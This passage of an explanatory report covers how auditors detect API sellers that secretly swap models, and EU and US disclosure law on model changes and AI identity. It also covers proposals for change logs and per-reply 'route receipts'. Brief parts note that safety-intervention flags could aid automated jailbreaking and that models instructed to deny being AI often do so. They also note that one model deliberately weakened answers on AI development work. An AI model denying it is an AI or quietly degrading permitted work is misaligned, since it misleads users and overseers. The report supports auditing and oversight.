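Honest sellers also make these tests harder, because they run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, which control how often the model picks less likely words. Some discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. A strict test will mistake these choices for a different model, but a test that allows for all of them may not detect any substitutions.

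*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, gets round this by using the fact that an unusual setting shifts all of a seller's replies a little, whereas occasional substitution leaves most replies unchanged and makes a few very odd. The method has three steps.

1. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model over each reply and measures how surprising every token is to it. They subtract the surprise the model would expect from its own writing, add up the differences, and divide by the normal spread. The result is a score, z. A reply that the model wrote itself should score around 0, and scores above 3 should be very rare.
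2. The auditor repeats the scoring at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to adding up to zero. This largely cancels any shift that affects every reply.
3. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest seller would plausibly produce, the seller fails.

To decide what counts are plausible, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use and simulates many audits of each. For each combination, they find the count that 95% of the simulated audits do not exceed, and they use the highest of these counts as the limit. The result depends heavily on which settings are included. One model's developer discourages repetition on its own service, and that service would have failed the audit if the auditor's combinations had not included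 such settings.

### Twenty foreign replies among two hundred

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests to a seller that secretly routes 10% of them to another model, so about 20 replies come from the substitute. In this invented example, genuine replies have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while substitute replies have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

The batch's average score is (180 × 0 + 20 × 2) ÷ 200, or 0.2. An honest seller running the real model at a slightly higher temperature could easily produce the same average by raising every score by 0.2. The average therefore can't distinguish the two sellers, and the method's second step also removes this 0.2 shift by bringing both averages back to about zero.

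The two batches still differ in their highest scores. The honest batch should contain about 0.3 replies that score above 3, so most such batches would contain none. In the other batch, roughly one foreign reply in five still scores above 3 after the correction, so the auditor should find about four. If the auditor allows at most two, the dishonest seller fails about four audits in five.

Even then, 16 of the 20 foreign replies look ordinary to the auditor, who catches the seller because of the other four.

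### What the method caught and missed

TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 apparently honest services that offered either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, both openly available models, through OpenRouter. It collected 143,955 responses in total from these services and six possible substitutes. The highest false-alarm rate for any of the 26 services was 6.9%, and most had far lower rates.

The table shows the share of dishonest sellers caught with 200 requests, for some of the substitutes. "Short" replies had at most 30 tokens. "Normal" replies had up to 400 and used the seller's default settings.

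| Advertised model | Substitute | Replies | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, outside host | Normal | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, developer's own host | Normal | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Normal | 94% | 100% | 100% |
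| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Normal | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With 10% substitution, the method caught at least 69% of dishonest sellers in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and reply length. After TokenRhythm adjusted two older kinds of test to allow for the same range of honest settings, they caught none in the short-reply trials. One was an adapted version of the test that compares sets of replies.

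The third row of the table shows a serious gap in detection. The previous version of Qwen went almost completely undetected when its own developer served it, even with twice as many requests. The same version was much easier to detect when an outside host served it, so how a seller runs the substitute can apparently matter as much as which model it is.

The dishonest sellers in these trials were also simulated. TokenRhythm mixed real replies from the substitutes with replies it generated from the genuine model, and the simulated sellers did not try to recognise an audit. The false-alarm figures leave out ten services with unusual features, such as heavy quantisation or an added system prompt, though an auditor would also meet such services in practice. Within those limits, the results are a large improvement on the older tests. Each audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and needs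 a few minutes on a specialised chip.

### What the tests can tell an ordinary user

Someone who gets one strange answer in a chat app can learn almost nothing from these methods. A genuine model sometimes writes an odd reply, and most of the replies from another model in the worked example looked normal. The evidence comes from a whole batch of replies, so it can support a claim about the seller over a period, such as "this service probably swaps some requests", but not a claim that a particular reply came from the wrong model.

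Ordinary users also lack the equipment to run API-TAIL. It requires the advertised model's weights (the numbers learned in training), which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. An outside auditor can use it to check a company that hosts an open model, but can't use it to check whether ChatGPT used GPT-6 Sol. Even for an open model, an app's hidden instructions would make the scores harder to interpret.

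The tests can't show motive either. A gateway that falls back to another model during an outage could fail an audit just as a dishonest one would. A single failure is better treated as a reason to test again. An honest service with a 6.9% chance of failing one audit has only about a 0.5% chance of failing two independent ones.

### What sealed hardware would add

Customers would not need to guess from the text if the seller's hardware could prove which model was running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this the most promising route to proof. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and model it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer's software then checks the signature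 and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

If the sealed software also signed every reply, the proof would cover each reply individually. A seller that swapped the model on one request in ten would have no valid signature for those replies, so mixing them with genuine ones would no longer hide the substitution. A company could also keep its model secret, since it would need to publish only the fingerprint. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, can show that a seller ran a given model without revealing the model's contents, but they currently take far too much computing for large models.

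Attestation works only if sellers adopt it, and shadow API operators who make money from substitution have a strong incentive not to. Customers could choose a seller that offers attestation, but they would still need someone they trust to confirm that a fingerprint belongs to the advertised model.

It would not have prevented all the faults described here, either. Anthropic's misconfigured servers were still running Sonnet 4, so a fingerprint of the model alone would have matched. Perplexity could have received valid proof that Haiku had answered and still shown its subscribers the wrong icon, unless the app let them check the proof themselves.

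## What the law and recent proposals would have providers disclose

Customers would have less need for audits if providers had to tell them about a switch. A 2019 European Union rule, which covers digital services from games to word processors, already gives consumers some protection when a company makes a service worse. Newer laws on chatbots mainly require companies to make clear that users are talking to a machine. Two papers from 2026 propose more detailed disclosure, one through public records of each change and the other through a short record attached to every reply.

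| Law | When a provider changes the model | When a chat ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | Clear notice, plus a right to leave if the change does more than minor harm | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No duty to tell the user | No duty to tell the user |
| California's SB 243 | No duty to tell the user | No specific rule, though users who express suicidal thoughts must get a crisis referral |

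### The European right to leave

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), often called the Digital Content Directive, applies to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. The company may always make changes that keep the service up to the standard the customer is entitled to. It may make other changes only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
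- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also explain what will change and when, reasonably far in advance and in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

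The preamble to the European Union's directive gives examples of valid reasons: a new technical environment, an increased number of users, and "other important operational reasons". A shortage of computing power after a rush of new customers would fit easily. The examples don't include safety, but the list is open, so a provider could argue that safety is a valid reason too.

The directive also protects people who pay with their personal data, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. It would probably cover a free chat service that trains new models on its users' conversations. It does not protect business customers, although member states can extend the protection to them. The consumer's claim is against the company they have a contract with, so if a study app replaces the model behind its tutor, the student has to complain to the app's operator,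 even if the model's provider forced the change.

Member states also decide what a company owes when something beyond its control stops the service. European subscribers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of an American government order may therefore have had different rights depending on their country.

### An annual subscription, halfway through

In an invented example, Joana, who writes crime stories as a hobby in Porto, pays €240 on 1 March for a year of a chat service. She chose it for one model, which the company advertised by name. On 1 September the company removes that model, moves her chats to a cheaper one and shows her a message in the app the same morning. Under its terms, it may change its models "at any time".

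The company's first problem is that its terms allow the change but give no reason for it. If the terms had given the cost of running older models as a reason, Joana could still have disputed whether that was an important operational reason. The in-app message may count as clear notice if it names the old model and its replacement, but "We've improved your experience" would not be enough.

Next is how much the change harms her, which is an objective test based on the purpose of the service and the quality and functions that are normal for services of its type. Joana has a good case if the old model could keep track of a 300-page plot and the new one can't, but a weaker one if she misses the old model's sense of humour. Many people who protested under #keep4o had lost a familiar voice or a companion, a loss that would be hard to prove under this test.

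If the harm to Joana is more than minor, a message on the day of the change comes too late, and one that disappears when she closes it isn't in a lasting form. She has until 1 October to leave. If she leaves on 15 September, she should get back €110 for the remaining five and a half months she paid for in advance. She can also ask for a free copy of the material she created in the service, in a common file format, but the company can withhold anything that is useful only inside its own app.

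The right to leave helps monthly subscribers much less, since they can usually cancel anyway and would get back a few weeks' fee at most. For them, the useful part of Article 19 is the advance notice. The directive doesn't define "reasonably in advance", so a court would have to decide whether the 15 days' notice GPT-4o subscribers got in 2026 was enough.

Article 19 fits a permanent replacement better than a switch that lasts for one message. A provider could argue that its router was always part of the service, so sending a sad message to another model changes nothing. A customer could reply that adding a new kind of routing during a subscription is a change, as OpenAI did when it began rerouting emotional messages in September 2025. No court appears to have ruled on either situation.

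### Two rulings on Amazon's advertisements

The closest German rulings concern video streaming. In January 2024 Amazon told its Prime subscribers in Germany by email that its films and series would contain advertisements from 5 February unless they paid an extra €2.99 a month. Consumer groups sued, and two Bavarian courts reached opposite conclusions about what Amazon had promised.

In the first ruling, *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München I found Amazon's email to subscribers misleading because it presented the introduction of advertisements as something they simply had to accept. In the court's view, subscribers had bought films without advertisements, apart from live programmes, and Amazon needed their consent to change that. It noted that the extra charge for avoiding advertisements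 was almost a third of the €8.99 monthly fee. It ordered Amazon to email subscribers a correction once the judgment became final.

The second, the BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), came from Bavaria's highest state court in July 2026, in a separate case that more than 180,000 consumers had joined. The court dismissed their claim for damages. It found that Amazon's terms did not promise ad-free films on Prime Video, while the terms for the music service in the same package promised ad-free music. Amazon had shown films without ads for years, but this did not oblige it to continue. Other streaming services also showed ads by then, so Prime Video still met the normal standard. The Munich ruling was not final at the time.

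Under the BayObLG's reasoning, Joana would have to show that her contract promised the model she lost. The advertisement naming it might help, but the court accepts an unwritten promise about quality only in clear cases. A provider that promises only "access to our models" would be in a strong position. The comparison with similar services would also weaken her case if every provider retires its models after a year or so. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the provider's announcement of a "change" and anything extra it charged for the old model would help her.

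The Munich court also held that Germany's version of Article 19 did not apply, because it covers only the permanent provision of a digital product. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which covers anything supplied "over a period of time", as a subscription is. The finding did not help Amazon, because Article 19 also permits companies to change a service within limits, and without it Amazon had no statutory right to do so without consent.

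A third case from July 2026 concerns cancelling soon after signing up. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) distinguished digital services from digital content by how closely the provider is involved while supplying the data. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU decides when streaming subscriptions are subject to the right of withdrawal*, a streaming offer that keeps changing and does more than supply fixed content is a service, so customers keep their 14-day right to withdraw. A chatbot that writes every answer on request would presumably be a service too. The right to withdraw would then help someone who subscribed for Fable 5 and lost it three days later, but it would not help Joana.

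### Laws about chatbots that seem human

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but does not require them to say which one. OpenAI can switch the model behind ChatGPT many times without breaching that duty, because users already know that they are talking to an AI.

Even this basic disclosure can fail. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that such laws give little guidance on reliable disclosure during a live conversation. The study used 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases to test whether models disclose that they are AI when someone asks. The models often did so under ordinary instructions, much less often when instructed to play a human character, and almost never when instructed to deny being AI.

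Gausen and colleagues want developers to build truthful answers to the question "Are you human?" into the model itself, so that an operator can't easily remove them. A chatbot could still play someone's girlfriend or maths tutor as long as it answered that question truthfully. They do not propose that it should also say whether the model has changed.

The AI Act also requires providers to document and monitor general-purpose models after release. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules use terms such as "substantial" change without making clear when a company must report or retest. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly covers retraining. A provider can introduce a new router or a stricter classifier without retraining the model, and users may notice the change immediately.

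California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 243*). At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break (California Legislature, *CA SB243*), and the reminder must say that the chatbot is not human (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025).

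Operators must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that they must publish their procedures and report to the state each year how many referrals they made.

None of these duties would have stopped Replika from changing its characters overnight, as it did in 2023, or required it to explain why. A companion app can close a chat with someone who has written about suicide, provided it has given them the referral. The annual reports should provide useful figures on crises, but they don't have to include the number of conversations an operator ended or moved to another model.

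### Scoring what providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience "without corresponding public disclosure". In their scoring, a notice counts as disclosure only if it links the change to a named version and a date. OpenAI announced in a blog post on 2 September 2025 that emotional routing would begin soon but gave no date, so the test later that month was probably a silent update.

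Under this definition, Fable 5's limit on AI development work arguably was not hidden, because Anthropic described it in the model's system card on the day of release. But users had no way of knowing when the limit weakened an answer, and the definition covers only the public announcement, not a notice on the affected reply.

Abraham and Bucknall wrote 29 questions to compare nine companies that offer their own models through an API. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chat app and the API, retirement, safety tests, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. The companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta had the fewest with 8. Cohere got 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chat apps did not apply to it.

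The companies publish a lot about their models, but much less of what outsiders would need to match a safety test to the model they are using.

| What outsiders can find | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Instructions for choosing a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
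| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API reply to a safety report | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 doesn't say which snapshot OpenAI tested. It reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic comes closest to linking its test results to the model customers use, because it uses fixed names for its newer models and says it ran the tests for Claude Opus 4.7 on the released version. But some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, and customers still can't check that the model answering them is the one in the report.

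Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models, on a separate set of four questions. Six got three points and Fireworks AI got two. The same model can behave differently depending on the host. For instance, Microsoft's Azure by default runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Only Together AI says how precisely it stores each model's numbers, and that precision can affect the model's answers.

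Replicate, another host, gives each deployed version a content hash, a short code calculated from its files that changes if the files change. This shows that companies could give testers a much more exact name to use in their reports, although a customer would still have to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the code.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. Meta's low total may partly reflect limited access, because its API had a waiting list during part of the study. The totals measure published information, which is a poor guide to how a company treats its users at a particular moment. For example, OpenAI came first even though it had started rerouting emotional messages without notifying users in the app.

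### Whether API responses disclose routing

Abraham and Bucknall left routing out of their scores because, they explain, none of the providers in their sample discloses in its API responses how it assigned a request. That claim is too broad if it includes the choice of model. According to Schmalbach, who checked the documentation in April 2026, Amazon's Bedrock, one of the seven hosts, can pick a model for each prompt and return the name of the one it used.

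The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. The model name GPT-5.2, which the subscriber found in a Codex log in February 2026, came from OpenAI's server. But the log came from OpenAI's own app, and API customers got an error instead of a different model. Anthropic's API names the model that answers after a fallback, but it only began doing so with Fable 5 in June, after Abraham and Bucknall had collected much of their evidence.

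The statement is more accurate about what happens when the model name stays the same. For example, the misconfigured servers that weakened Claude Sonnet 4's answers in August 2025 were running the right model, so its name would not have revealed the fault.

None of the 29 questions covers whether a company tells users when it switches models, so a company's score is the same whether it labels every fallback or hides them all.

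### Contracts that discourage outside tests

A customer who suspects a switch can test the service, but the contract may forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms or ban competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere explicitly bans use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them.

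Those broader rules ban benchmarking only on a strict reading, since comparing a hundred answers to see whether a model has changed isn't building a rival product. But the companies decide how to enforce their terms, and a university that depends on API access may not want to risk losing it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns.

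Abraham and Bucknall propose a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. If testers had to give notice before the test, a dishonest provider could run the advertised model only until they had finished.

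### Changes that would trigger a notice

In place of vague terms such as "material change", Abraham and Bucknall propose specific events that would oblige a provider to act.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a new dangerous ability, or refuses far more or fewer requests in a fixed set of safety tests | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
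| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than an agreed amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, router or computing budget | Log the change within a set time |

The component trigger would cover most of the changes that ChatGPT and Claude users complained about. OpenAI would have had to log the start of emotional routing in September 2025 and the end of automatic switching for free users that December, even if it argued that the changes were too small to matter.

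The capability and drift triggers would need agreed thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also warn that a provider might keep answers to the fixed prompts stable while the model's other behavior changes. Regulators could replace the prompts regularly or let trusted testers use secret ones, but this would only reduce the problem.

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, the extra scrutiny and the loss of flexibility, and reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to report changes. The comparison shows that such rules can work in industries that keep developing new products. But a chat service may adjust its classifiers far more often than a manufacturer alters an aircraft. If the service logged each change only as "classifier updated", it would meet the requirement, but the public would learn very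 little from hundreds of such entries.

Users also can't learn from a log whether a change affected a particular answer. A ChatGPT subscriber who read that the service had begun routing emotional conversations to another model would still have to guess which replies came from that model.

### A receipt for each reply

Schmalbach proposes that AI services keep a "route receipt" for every reply, a short record of how the system produced it. In the published format, each receipt must include a receipt number, a request number and the time. It must also record whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety system intervened, roughly where the provider processed the request, whether the reply was complete, and which details the provider has hidden. Optional fields cover the model requested, the model that answered, the service tier, the effort spent on reasoning, and any tools or documents used.

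The earlier example of Tomas, an invented user who mentioned his father's funeral while drafting a novel with GPT-4o, shows what a receipt might contain, apart from the identification numbers.

| Field | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Time served | 4 October 2025, 20:14 | When the reply was sent |
| Requested model | GPT-4o | The model Tomas had picked |
| Resolved model | GPT-5 Instant | The model that answered |
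| Type of model name | Moving alias | "GPT-4o" could point to different versions |
| Fallback | Occurred, reason "policy" | A rule caused the switch, rather than an outage |
| Safety | Intervened | A safety system acted on the message |
| Region | Provider default | Tomas had not chosen where OpenAI processes his data |
| Completion | Complete | Nothing cut the reply short |
| Redactions | Safety category, reason "safety", visible to auditors | OpenAI has hidden the type of risk it suspected |

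Filling in the receipt reveals three weaknesses in its format. The list of visible safety actions includes blocking, masking, rewriting and refusing, but not switching to another model, so the switch has to go under "fallback". The format also has no clear entry for a deliberately weakened answer like those Fable 5 gave in June. More seriously, both model names are optional, so a provider could issue a valid receipt that shows a fallback without naming either model.

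The redaction rules are better designed. A provider may hide a field for reasons such as privacy, security or trade secrets, but the receipt must name the field and give the reason. Readers can then distinguish information the company withheld from information it never recorded. Schmalbach would let providers withhold the model's private reasoning, the router's formulas, and any details that would help people get around the safeguards.

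The amount disclosed would depend on the reader. Tomas might see only "model changed" and "safety restriction applied". A developer would also see the model's name or general type and a broad reason for the switch. Administrators would see totals, such as how often fallbacks occurred, and auditors would get the most complete disclosure.

Schmalbach uses a fictional legal software company to show how a receipt could help with an investigation. A contract summary has left out an important exception, and the company doesn't know why. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred and that the request got the priority service the company had paid for. It also shows that the alias had moved to a newer model since the company's own tests. Engineers can then rerun the request on the old version and check whether the summary improves.

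The proposal hasn't been tested on users. Schmalbach presents a format, surveys documentation, and suggests measuring how often aliases move and whether fallbacks are visible when a provider fails. Liu and colleagues' later tests of the gateway Bifrost come close to the second measurement. Their results support the case for a standard record, but don't show whether people would understand a receipt or trust the service more because of it.

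### Evaders, trade secrets and notices nobody reads

A receipt could help people get round a safeguard. To limit this risk, Schmalbach proposes giving broad categories and keeping thresholds secret. That protects the details of a classifier, but "Safety: intervened" would still give an automated attack such as boundary-point jailbreaking the yes-or-no signal it needs. The format lets a provider mark the whole safety field as redacted, but doing so only when the classifier had acted would give the same signal. To avoid that, the provider would have to redact the field on every reply, which would make the field useless to honest users too.

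Receipts carry a security risk, and providers will have to decide case by case whether it is worth taking. OpenAI and Anthropic already take it for hacking requests, since Codex and Claude both show users a notice when such a request triggers a model switch. That makes it hard to argue that a similar notice for a sad message would be too dangerous.

The trade-secret objection is weaker. A provider doesn't have to publish its router's formula to say that it used another model because the first was overloaded. Several companies already return the model's name or the service tier. Some may worry more that receipts would embarrass them by showing how often they give paying customers a cheaper model at busy times, but customers have a good reason to want that information.

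The third objection is that nobody would read the receipts. Schmalbach agrees that most people wouldn't, and suggests showing them only a small label they can open. Gausen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people stop noticing labels they see constantly. But a record can be useful even if few people look at it. In September 2025, a handful of users found the safety model by inspecting ChatGPT's technical data, and OpenAI publicly explained the routing within a day or so. With receipts, people who can't read network traffic could make the same kind of discovery.

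Receipts could also create a privacy problem. If Tomas had used a work account, a detailed log might show an administrator that one of his messages had set off a system for detecting distress. Schmalbach recognises that the records can contain sensitive information about users, and would normally give administrators totals. In a company with five employees, though, even a total could identify him. Providers would need to delete safety entries quickly or keep them out of workplace logs.

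Finally, the company that routes the request also writes the receipt. A receipt based on the faulty record behind Perplexity's wrong labels would have repeated the mistake, and a reseller that secretly swaps models could put the expected model's name on every receipt. Sealed hardware would make such deliberately false receipts much harder to produce, but it would not show that the company's stated reason for a switch was true.
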